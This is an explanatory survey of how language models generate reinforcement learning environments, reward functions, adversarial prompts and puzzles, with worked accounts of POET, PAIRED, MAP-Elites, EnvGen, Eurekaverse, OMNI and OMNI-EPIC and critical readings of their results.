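# Language models as generators of reinforcement learning environments, reward functions, adversarial prompts and puzzles

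## Environments, rewards, prompts and puzzles as text a model can write

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in some setting and receives a score, and training adjusts it to score higher. For most of the field's history, people built the settings and wrote the scoring rules by hand. Since about 2022, researchers have given more of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from text and code. A language model can write a game level, a simulated website, the code that computes a score, a prompt meant to draw unsafe behaviour out of another model, or a programming puzzle. Each of these is an artefact, the model that writes it is the generator, and the system that trains on it is the learner. Sometimes the generator and the learner are the same model.

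### Reinforcement learning in one small game

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a word-guessing game, written in a few lines of Python, that has all the necessary parts of an environment. The program picks a secret five-letter word and allows six guesses. The state is the whole situation at one moment: the secret word and the number of guesses left. An action is a guess. The transition is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action; here, each guess reduces the number of guesses left by one. The reward is 1 for the right word and 0 for anything else. The observation is what the player sees, which is a letter-by-letter report on the guess but never the secret word itself.

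A policy is the player's rule for choosing actions. When a language model plays, the model is the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over one complete play, or episode. Later rewards usually count for less, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a win on the third guess is worth 0.81 and a win on the sixth about 0.59. Training changes the policy to raise its average return.

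Programs expose an environment, meaning the whole simulated task, through two functions. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the standard software library for this purpose, defines `reset` as the function that puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode, and `step` as the function that carries out one action and is the only way to move the simulation forward. Each call to `step` returns the new observation, the reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Training software needs only these two functions, so it can run the word game, or any other environment that has them, without task-specific code.

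The reward in the word game is easy to write because success is unmistakable. Most rewards take more thought. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a rule that adds 130 times the distance gained at each step, subtracts small amounts for tilting and motor effort, and subtracts 100 for a fall. On difficult ground, walkers trained directly under this rule moved forward to the first serious obstacle and stopped, since standing still carried no penalty and falling carried a large one.

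### Why training material became scarce

Language models first improved by imitating human-written text, but Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warned in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that high-quality training text may soon run out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that datasets made under human supervision are expensive and cannot go beyond what their makers know. A model that learns by acting produces its own data, but it needs environments to act in. Liu and colleagues therefore see the supply of environments as the bottleneck.

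Prices and investment also suggest that environments are scarce. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered input from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. A single task usually cost $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). However, many of the people who call environments scarce also sell them, and spending on environments is still small compared with the cost of computing. The stronger reason to believe in the shortage is that learners use tasks up.

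GRPO, a common training method for language models, works only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts in eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, each success gets a credit of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards whatever the successful attempts did. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and they reported that a task might be worth discarding once the success rate reaches about 70%. Researchers use "learnability" to mean the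 useful range between those points. As the model improves, fewer tasks in a fixed pool remain in that range.

A language model can refill the pool because environments, reward functions, prompts and puzzles can all be written as text. Liu and colleagues point out that any environment a computer can run can be written as a program. A reward function is a few lines of code, a prompt is a sentence or a paragraph, and a programming puzzle is a short program that accepts or rejects an answer. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system that invents board games, lists environments, reward functions, adversarial prompts and puzzles together as products of similar techniques. Writing such things takes little effort, but writing good ones is harder. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that people had used AI coding tools to produce many buggy website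 copies that were useless for training.

### The common loop

Methods for all four kinds of artefact therefore surround the generator with checks and go round a loop of five steps.

| Step | Environment | Reward function | Adversarial prompt | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Write settings or code for a task | Write code that computes the reward | Write a prompt or vary an earlier one | Write a puzzle, often with an answer |
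| 2. Check validity | Run the code and look for errors | Confirm that the code runs in the simulator | Drop near-copies of earlier prompts | Run the puzzle on a known answer |
| 3. Run | The learner acts in it | The learner trains on it | The target model replies | The solver attempts it |
| 4. Score | Measure success or progress | Apply a separate success measure | A judge compares replies | A checker tests the answer |
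| 5. Feed back | Aim the next task at weak skills or new ground | Show the generator how training went | Keep the more effective prompt | Store the puzzle or train on it |

The target is the model under attack. A checker is anything that decides whether an artefact is valid or an answer is correct, and a judge is a language model that grades what code cannot. Reward functions need a separate measure of success, usually supplied by people, because a reward function used to grade itself could score any behaviour as a success. The fifth step depends on whether the generator is frozen or trained. A frozen generator keeps the same weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), so feedback can reach it only through its prompt or a store of earlier artefacts. If the generator is trained, the feedback changes its weights. Eureka, which writes reward functions for simulated robots,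 has a frozen generator, and SPADE has a trained one.

Validity checks can be a large part of a system's design. Todd and colleagues run the quickest ones first. A board game that does not compile scores −3, and one that nobody can play scores −2. The program then plays the game 100 times with random moves and gives it −1 if one side wins far too often or if most positions offer no choice of move. Games that pass go on to a slower test, in which players that search ahead play each one ten times. The final score is the harmonic mean of six measures, including balance and the share of games without a draw. A single low score pulls this mean down sharply. For example, five perfect scores and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.85 but a harmonic mean of only 0.4. To save time, the system also stops every game after 50 moves a side and records a draw, so a good long game has little chance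 of surviving.

### From random levels to environments that fit the learner

Automatic generation is older than language models. Procedural generation produces game content from rules and random numbers. In Todd and colleagues' short history, the first program to invent whole games was METAGAME, which drew chess-like games at random from a grammar with probabilities set by its designer. From 2008, other researchers used evolutionary search to create games, and one of the results, the board game *Yavalath*, went on sale. Procedural generation can produce unlimited levels, but only of the kinds its rules allow. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* describes the trade-off as more tasks in exchange for less variety and a weaker reward signal. Mechanize sells environments and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the trade-off is real.

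Random levels are also generated without regard to who will play them. POET, by Wang and colleagues, was an early attempt to develop environments and learners together. It starts with a walker on flat ground. Five properties describe the terrain: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the surface. Once a walker does well enough on its own course, POET randomly changes some of these values to make new courses. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. Each walker keeps training on its own course, but POET occasionally tests walkers on each other's courses and moves one across if it does better than the walker already there.

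The transfers matter because a walker may need to train on an unrelated course to learn a hard skill. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained walkers from scratch on each one five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, below the 230 required to count a course as solved.

Somebody had to pick POET's limits of 50 and 300. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would find the right difficulty automatically. They called the general problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the learner. Filling them in at random rarely produces anything like a maze. An adversary trained to make the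 learner fail does no better, because it can wall off the goal.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second player. The learner is the protagonist, the newcomer is the antagonist, and both play every maze that the adversary builds. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

A maze on which the antagonist averages 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2 gives the adversary the difference, 0.6. The adversary gets 0 if the goal is walled off, because both players get 0, or if the maze is trivial, because both get the full return. When quicker solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, which is roughly what a good teacher would set. As the protagonist improves, it learns to solve the easy mazes, so the adversary has to build harder ones.

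Strictly, regret compares the learner with the best possible player, but PAIRED uses the antagonist in that player's place. A maze that neither the learner nor the antagonist can solve therefore scores zero, even if a stronger player could solve it. This approximation still helped in experiments. On a hand-made labyrinth that no player had trained on, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners trained against the plain adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On a second, harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

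Both systems search a space that people defined in advance. No setting of POET's terrain values can add a door or a second walker. *Enhanced POET* (2020) listed the original test domain as one of the method's limitations. Environments written as code don't have that limit, but it is much less clear how to search among them.

### Keeping many good answers

A generator of training material needs variety, because an agent learns little more from a thousand versions of the best maze than from one. Ordinary search keeps the best solution it has found and tries to improve it, whereas quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method that most later work borrows. The user picks a measure of performance and some features, and the features divide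 an archive into cells. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with its combination of features.

In a search for robots, for example, the measure of performance could be speed and the features could be height and weight. With two values for each feature, the archive has four cells. Suppose the initial random robots fill two cells, one with a short, light robot of speed 4 and the other with a tall, heavy robot of speed 2. The algorithm then picks an occupied cell at random, copies its robot with a random change (a mutation), and tests the copy.

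- The tall, heavy robot yields a tall, light one with speed 1. Its cell is empty, so it stays, although it is the slowest robot so far.
- The short, light robot yields another short, light one with speed 3. The occupant is faster, and the newcomer goes.
- The tall, light robot yields a short, light one with speed 5, which replaces the occupant with speed 4.

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | empty |
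| Tall | 1 | 2 |

The fastest robot descends from the slowest, which a search for speed alone would have discarded. The empty cell may stay empty because no such robot can exist or because the search never finds one.

The results depend heavily on the choice of features, which is obvious for robots but not for games. Todd and colleagues began with 510 properties of board games, compressed them statistically into two axes and divided each axis into 40 intervals, giving 1,600 cells. The two axes capture only about 28% of the variation between games, but adding more axes made the archive less diverse. For adversarial prompts, people can name the axes directly. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses the type of risk and the style of attack.

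### Language models as the source of variation

MAP-Elites needs a way to make random changes, and for code that was long the weak point. A small change to a robot's leg length gives a slightly different robot, but, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains, a random change to a character in a program usually breaks it, and the number of possible changes is enormous. Researchers in genetic programming, who use evolutionary search to evolve programs, coped by restricting mutation to hand-picked building blocks in specially designed languages.

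In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed using a language model to mutate programs. They trained one on edits from the code-sharing site GitHub, each paired with the programmer's short message about its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model produced a plausible edit. In one test, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function and allowed a single mutation to repair them all. With five bugs, conventional random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the language model sometimes succeeded. General models with suitable instructions did even better on this test, so the special training was unnecessary. In the main experiment, the researchers combined their trained model with MAP-Elites. Starting from one mediocre hand-written example, this system produced hundreds of thousands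 of working programs that build simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's training.

The idea spread quickly, and Hughes and colleagues later described foundation models, which include language models, as general mutation operators. But language models vary programs in a biased way. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, good or bad. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, and most of the remaining novelty came from swapping details such as left for right. Conventional random mutation of the same starting programs produced nothing comparable. The programs were tiny and the experiment left out selection and archives by design, so the results are weak evidence of how far a complete system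 would narrow. They do suggest that an archive has to do more to maintain variety when a language model supplies the changes, because the model tends to return to familiar forms.

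## How EnvGen has a language model write game settings

In the simplest kind of environment for a language model to write, people build the game and decide which settings can change, and the model chooses their values. Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested this in *EnvGen*, where GPT-4 chose settings for a game used to train a small game-playing network. POET changed its terrain values at random, whereas a language model can use general knowledge to choose values, such as the fact that mining iron takes a pickaxe. It can also consider which skills the learner still lacks, if it is given that information.

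### Crafter and the settings template

Most of the experiments use Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Every episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 cells, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees a small image of its surroundings and has to eat, drink, sleep and survive monsters. The game has 22 achievements, and many depend on others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, and collecting the iron requires a stone pickaxe. An agent that has just started training almost never completes this chain, so it almost never receives the reward it needs to learn the last steps.

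The settings can shorten the chain. Zala and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the game, a list of its objectives and rules, and a blank form in JSON, a common text format for settings. The form has these options:

- the terrain, which can be grassland, mountain, beaches or the natural mix
- how common coal, iron, diamonds and trees are, on three levels
- how many saplings and pieces of wood, stone, coal, iron and diamond the player starts with, from 0 to 9 of each
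- which of six tools the player starts with (pickaxes and swords of wood, stone and iron)

The settings allow about 20 billion combinations. For example, a learner that starts with a stone pickaxe in a mountain world where iron is common can practise mining it almost at once. The form also makes it easy to guarantee that configurations are valid. The simulators could handle all 109 that GPT-4 wrote for the experiments.

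### Four cycles, four calls

The learner is a network of under 5 million parameters that trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One cycle goes as follows.

1. GPT-4 fills in four sets of settings and explains what each should teach.
2. The learner trains in the four resulting environments for 0.12 million steps in total.
3. It trains in the original game for another 0.12 million steps, so that it doesn't become too specialised in the generated versions.
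4. The researchers measure its success rate on every achievement in the original game and send GPT-4 the list, with entries such as "collect coal: 38% ± 6%".

GPT-4 uses the list to write the next four sets. In one example, the learner was poor at collecting coal after the first cycle, so GPT-4 wrote settings that gave it practice. A cycle later, the learner was weak at making stone pickaxes, and GPT-4 changed the settings again.

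After four cycles the learner trains for 1 million steps in the original game, and only this last stretch counts towards its score. The whole schedule takes 1.96 million steps and four calls to GPT-4, which cost about 15 cents.

### Why the score rises and the reward hardly moves

Crafter's score is

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the learner unlocks achievement i. This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't bring the whole score to zero.

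The logarithm gives rare achievements much more weight. Raising the success rate of a rare achievement from 1% to 10% increases the sum by ln(11/2), or about 1.70. Raising that of a common achievement from 80% to 89% increases it by only ln(90/81), or about 0.105. For a learner with a score of 26.4, the first improvement adds about 2.2 points and the second about 0.13.

The game gives a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks an achievement in an episode, and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Raising the success rate on any achievement by nine percentage points therefore adds 0.09 to the average reward, whatever the starting rate. EnvGen raised the score from 26.4 to 32.2 but the average reward only from 12.1 to 12.6. Raising the success rate on two or three achievements from 1% to 10% would be enough to explain the entire rise in the score, but would add less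 than 0.3 to the average reward.

Hafner chose the geometric mean because he considered it a real advance to find a diamond 1% of the time instead of never, but not to collect wood slightly more often. As a result, researchers train learners on one quantity and rank them by another. EnvGen's gain is in breadth and came largely from making stone and iron tools.

### How much of the gain comes from feedback

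The table gives results for the same PPO network, which differ only in the training it received before the 1 million steps that count.

| Training before the final 1M steps | Score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.96M steps in the original game | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| Generated settings, easy to hard | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Generated settings, hardest ones (adversarial) | 26.8 | 12.2 |
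| Generated settings, never updated | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generated settings, updated after each cycle | 32.2 | 12.6 |

The right baseline for EnvGen's score of 32.2 is 26.4, which the small network reached through longer training alone. Longer training therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from 15.5 to 32.2. It also makes EnvGen's win over an agent in which GPT-4 plays the game directly somewhat less impressive, because that agent's score of 27.3 was less than a point above the baseline. EnvGen's cost advantage is much clearer, since the GPT-4 agent needs about 2,700 calls and $270 to play one episode.

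Of the remaining 5.8 points, 3.5 come from using generated settings at all and 2.3 from updating them. The 2.3-point gain is less certain than it looks, because other design choices change the score by about as much. When Zala and colleagues varied the number of environments per cycle, the score ranged from 29.1 with two to 32.2 with four, and updating the settings 40 times instead of four gave 30.8. The default scored best in both comparisons. Each average covers 30 runs, but those runs started from only three different sets of generated environments.

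Training in generated settings doesn't always help. Neither the easy-to-hard curriculum nor the adversarial one did noticeably better than extra training time in the original game. For both, GPT-4 wrote 16 environments and the researchers ranked them by how well a separate test learner did in each. In the easy-to-hard curriculum, training moved from the easiest four to the hardest four. In the adversarial curriculum, the learner trained on the hardest four, then GPT-4 wrote a new batch and the researchers repeated the selection.

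The choice of generator also mattered. With settings that never changed, the learner scored 26.3 with DeepSeek Coder 33B and 21.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is worse than using no generated settings. Zala and colleagues also hid the meaning of the options from GPT-4 by giving them names such as "parameter1" and "item4". This lowered the score from 32.2 to 28.5, even with feedback. GPT-4's knowledge of what iron and pickaxes are for apparently helped at least as much as feedback on the learner's performance.

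EnvGen also helped a stronger learner, Achievement Distillation, which adds training on predicting the next achievement. Its score rose from 31.8 to 35.3. Human experts score 50.5, but their average reward of 14.3 is only slightly above that learner's 13.7, again because of how the score weights rare achievements.

In the second game, Heist, the player has to steal a gem from a maze with three coloured locks. GPT-4 wrote settings for this game only once, without feedback. A learner trained for 5 million steps in the generated settings and 20 million in the original game stole the gem in 37.7% of test episodes, compared with 25.9% for one that spent all 25 million steps in the original game. The results varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 13.2 points. The gap is probably not due to chance, but ten seeds per method aren't enough to rule that out.

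### The limits of a form

Like POET, GPT-4 can set only the options that people have exposed. It can't add a monster to Crafter, change a recipe or shorten the night, and somebody has to build a new form for each new game. *EnvHarness* (2026) objects that this takes deep, manual engineering for every domain, although its own method also needs a small piece of connecting code for each environment. In *MAESTRO* (2025), where a language model adapts settings for several agents that train together, loosening the prompt's constraints allowed more varied settings but tended to make the difficulty less stable.

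Crafter is also a small test by current standards. *CrafterDojo* (2025) likens it to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to try out image classifiers before moving to harder problems. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a plain PPO learner obtains almost every achievement in a fast version of the game after 10 billion steps and finds a diamond in 35.0% of episodes. That learner had about 5,000 times as many steps as EnvGen's and received the game state as symbols instead of images. EnvGen's settings are best seen as a way to save steps, since ordinary training eventually reaches most of the same skills.

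### Eurekaverse: from settings to terrain

Eurekaverse, which Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, gives the language model more freedom. It trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacle courses. GPT-4o writes each course as a short Python function that returns eight goals for the robot to reach in order and a grid of ground heights for an area of 12 by 4 metres. The function can describe ramps, gaps, stairs or anything else that fits the grid, but not tunnels, because each point on the grid has only one height.

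The extra freedom leads to more failures. Only a little over half of GPT-4o's courses passed a check for runtime errors and impossible heights.

Training takes five rounds. In each round, eight copies of the robot's policy train separately, each on its own set of courses. The researchers then test all eight on every course written so far, and the best usually becomes the starting point for the next round. GPT-4o receives the courses that the best policy trained on, together with statistics on how it did, and rewrites them under three rules:

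- If the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, make the course harder.
- If it reached fewer than 20%, make the course easier.
- Otherwise, keep the difficulty and change the obstacles.

Liang and colleagues tested the final policy on 20 types of obstacle that GPT-4o had not seen. It reached nearly two more of the eight goals than a policy trained on courses designed by human experts, and it did almost as well as a policy trained on the test obstacles themselves. It also outperformed the policy trained on human-designed courses on a real robot, which jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. The policy trained on human-designed courses damaged the robot on the ramp, and the researchers stopped those trials early.

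In one control experiment on feedback, GPT-4o received no statistics and was told to make the courses harder every time. The policy at first improved about as quickly as it did with the full method, then got worse as the courses became too hard for it. This shows that raising difficulty without regard to the policy's performance can hurt training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing feedback, because a generator without feedback need not keep raising the difficulty. Policies also did worse than the full method when they trained only on the first round's courses, only on the last round's, or on courses written purely for variety.

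### Later tests of feedback

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) provides a more direct test. In it, a language model writes levels as code, an approach covered in the next section, for Craftax, a larger and much deeper game of the same kind as Crafter. The learner reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for ordinary training. These returns are out of a possible 226, so they can't be compared with Crafter scores. In one variant, the generator kept writing new levels but no longer received the learner's results or the earlier level it would otherwise have built on. The return then fell to 41.12, slightly below that of ordinary training.

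In EnvGen, by contrast, settings that never changed kept more than half of the gain. The length of the game may explain the difference. A few well-chosen worlds can cover much of Crafter, but Craftax is longer, and the learner soon outgrows levels written without regard to its progress. Mitsides and colleagues also found that the choice of generator still mattered in 2026, since smaller models from the same family lowered the return to 45.88 and 44.38.

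Fixed rules can also use feedback, without a language model. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such rules to choose practice tasks in Craftax and to make them easier or harder according to the learner's success rate. The return was 46.70, against 41.91 for ordinary training. This is close to what Mitsides and colleagues got with their mid-sized generator and below their best result. The researchers had to build in knowledge of the game's recipes, floors and dependencies between achievements. When they froze the difficulty of each task, the return was still 46.10, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adjusting difficulty therefore added little, but this doesn't show that feedback was useless, because the rules for choosing tasks still responded to the learner.

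The model being trained can also choose the settings itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to guide several agents across a grid without collisions or falls into holes. Between training rounds, the model read a breakdown of its own failures and rewrote the settings for the next round: how many problems to include at each map size, how many holes, and how often an agent would have to wait. It then solved 51.67% of three-agent problems, compared with 40.42% for the same model trained on one random set of settings. When the untrained version of the model chose the settings, the trained model solved 45.21%.

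In the best settings, only 5% and later 3% of the training problems used the largest maps, because the model failed on them too often to learn much. However, random settings are a weak baseline, and the method was sensitive to its prompt. When Chen and colleagues added a full description of the training algorithm to the prompt, the result dropped to 38.83%, below the result for random settings.

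## How OMNI-EPIC has a language model program whole tasks

In Eurekaverse, a language model designs the terrain, but people decide the robot's task and how to reward it. OMNI-EPIC has the model decide these too, by writing a program that builds the world, moves the objects in it, computes the reward and ends the episode. The model can so invent tasks that a fixed set of parameters wouldn't allow, such as lowering a drawbridge or toppling a row of dominoes.

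This freedom makes it harder to choose what to train on. Programs can describe endless tasks that a robot would gain little from learning, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots. OMNI-EPIC therefore prompts a language model to identify interesting tasks, an idea from an earlier system called OMNI.

### OMNI: a language model as judge of interest

One established way to choose among many tasks is to follow learning progress, the recent change in the learner's success rate on each task. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, measured it with two running averages of the success rate, one of which reacts more slowly than the other:

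learning progress = |f(fast average) − f(slow average)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A difference between 5% and 10% counts as about 0.18, but one between 90% and 95% counts as only 0.006. The learner mostly practises the tasks with the highest values.

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. Once a learner in Crafter can collect one piece of wood, it also starts to improve at collecting two, three or ten pieces, and its practice time is split among all these tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a language model as a filter. Their procedure marks the task with the highest success rate as interesting and asks the model which of the others are boring by comparison. It repeats this with the unsorted task that has the highest success rate until every task is sorted. It then multiplies the weights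 of the boring tasks by 0.001, so the learner hardly ever practises them.

The Crafter test used GPT-3 as the judge and left out the survival part of the game. The test had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated them with higher numbers, and 1,023 that the learner always failed. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, GPT-4 judged 1,364 tasks. The third test used AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, with no fixed task list. GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the conditions for completing them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two games and 60% in the kitchen.

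| | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The kitchen result is the weakest evidence on whether OMNI picks interesting tasks. The two methods compared with OMNI there drew on randomly assembled tasks with up to ten stages, most of which were too hard, so OMNI's lead may mainly show that GPT-4 can suggest feasible tasks.

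In Crafter and BabyAI, all three methods chose from the same tasks, and OMNI did almost as well as a version with a perfect judge. However, GPT-3's Crafter prompt revealed how the researchers had defined boring tasks, because all three of its examples showed that numbered repeats of a mastered task are boring. OMNI also won when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of the interesting ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". These tests show that a language model can recognise redundant tasks when people have already decided what counts as redundant, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can judge how interesting a task is without such a definition.

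### One task from proposal to archive

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to tasks written as code. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. The archive starts with three task descriptions: cross a coloured bridge with gaps, climb some stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. In one run, an early task was a rainbow bridge.

**Retrieval.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and looks up the most similar ones, including up to five that the robot has learned and up to five that it has failed. To compare tasks, it turns each task's description and code into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system based the rainbow bridge on the original bridge with gaps and a newer one whose segments moved up and down.

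Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and proposes a new task in words. It is prompted to choose a task that is both interesting and within reach of the robot's current skills. Here, it combined the two bridges into one with gaps and moving segments.

The same model then writes the environment in Python. The `reset` function puts the robot on the start platform, and `step` moves six coloured segments up and down on a two-second cycle. At each step, the robot receives 1 for staying up or −1 after a fall, plus its speed towards the far platform in metres per second. Separate functions end the episode after a fall and check for success.

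If the code produces an error, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times. If the code still fails, the system drops the task.

**Judging interest.** GPT-4o compares the finished task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. The standard in its prompt is easy to meet, because a task qualifies if it is novel, surprising, fun to watch, useful or not too easy.

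The robot trains with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2 million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Each task gets its own policy, which starts from the policy trained on the most similar task, in this case the bridge with moving segments.

The robot learned to cross the rainbow bridge, so the task entered the archive as a success. When a robot fails, a language model can revise the environment once, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If training fails again, the task enters the archive as a failure. Failures influence later proposals. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks involved no pushing, and after it failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles.

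### When the success check is wrong

Faldor and colleagues keep the success check separate from the reward. In the rainbow bridge task, for example, a robot that stands still gets a reward of 1 at every step but never passes the success check. Training doesn't use the success check, so the robot has no incentive to exploit it.

This protection is weaker when one model writes both functions and makes the same mistake in each. In one generated task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone. In the published code, both the reward and the success check measure the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's, so the robot could succeed by driving into the zone without the cube. In another task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb on the box and jump onto the wall, but any contact with the wall passes the success check. Mistakes can also make a task harder. The rainbow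 bridge's check uses the platform's thickness, apparently in place of its length, so the robot has to get within 25 cm of the centre of a platform 3 metres long.

Fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its tasks. They agreed with the automatic checks 72.7% of the time, so the counts of learned tasks below are approximate.

### How many tasks the system produced, and how many the robot learned

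In the longest run, which lasted 200 iterations, Faldor and colleagues trained no robot and assumed that every task would be learned, to save computing time. The generated tasks differed greatly from the three starting tasks and included a dodgeball arena, a conveyor belt and a restaurant where the robot sets tables.

Some of these tasks look impossible for the robot. The model's published prompt states that the robot can't pick things up, yet one task requires it to clean a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in bins. The code is also much simpler than the description. It counts a brick as picked up once the robot touches it, and it represents an excavator with a swinging arm as a ball that moves in a circle. The run shows how varied the model's proposals can be, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn from them.

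Five shorter runs included training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the interest judge rejected one. Over all five runs, the median share of tasks learned was 63.2%, compared with 36.8% when training on the same tasks started from scratch each time. Earlier tasks therefore helped with later ones, although the policies carried over from them had also had more training in total.

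To measure diversity, the researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided the map into a 50 by 50 grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive and a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor judged whether tasks were interesting. The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but with only three runs per method, an exact version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of the alternative. In the shorter runs with training, the differences in diversity were not always significant. The embeddings also include the task descriptions, so mentioning an excavator in the description can make a task look different even if the environment doesn't contain one.

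A second measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually learned, and that a language model rated as interesting. OMNI-EPIC also did better on this measure, over five runs per method. The measure is partly circular, because OMNI-EPIC itself uses a language model to select interesting tasks. However, OMNI-EPIC kept its lead when the researchers dropped the interest requirement, which is better evidence that the archive and the emphasis on interest helped.

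Further experiments changed one part of the system at a time, and the number of learned tasks fell well below 16:

| Change | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| Examples drawn at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

The zero suggests that interest alone is a poor guide for choosing tasks, because a model asked for interesting tasks proposed ones that the robot couldn't learn. But the prompt in that experiment also asked for rich environments with many objects, which would itself make tasks harder. The results for these changes appear to come from single runs, so their direction matters more than the exact numbers.

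### Whether a model's sense of interest is a usable guide

OMNI-EPIC's experiments support using a language model to avoid repetition over a few dozen tasks. They don't show that the model's judgements of what is interesting match people's, because the human volunteers assessed only whether the robot had succeeded. In the run described in detail, the model that screened tasks for interest rejected just one, so asking for interesting tasks in the proposal prompt may have mattered more than the screening. Zhang and colleagues expected any model used to judge interest to show flaws once a system optimised against it.

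*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of what models choose when left to explore. The experiment recreated Picbreeder, a 2008 website where people bred images by picking favourites from a set of random variations. Users could publish their results and start from each other's images, and over the years they built up a diverse collection that nobody had planned. In the new version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can process images, replaced the users. In each session it started from a published image or a random set, chose parents over 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each setting had six runs.

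The first score in the table measures how well the collection covers 1,824 everyday objects. The other two measure how widely the images and their captions spread out in an embedding space. Higher is better for all three.

| Who made the choices | Objects | Visual variety | Caption variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
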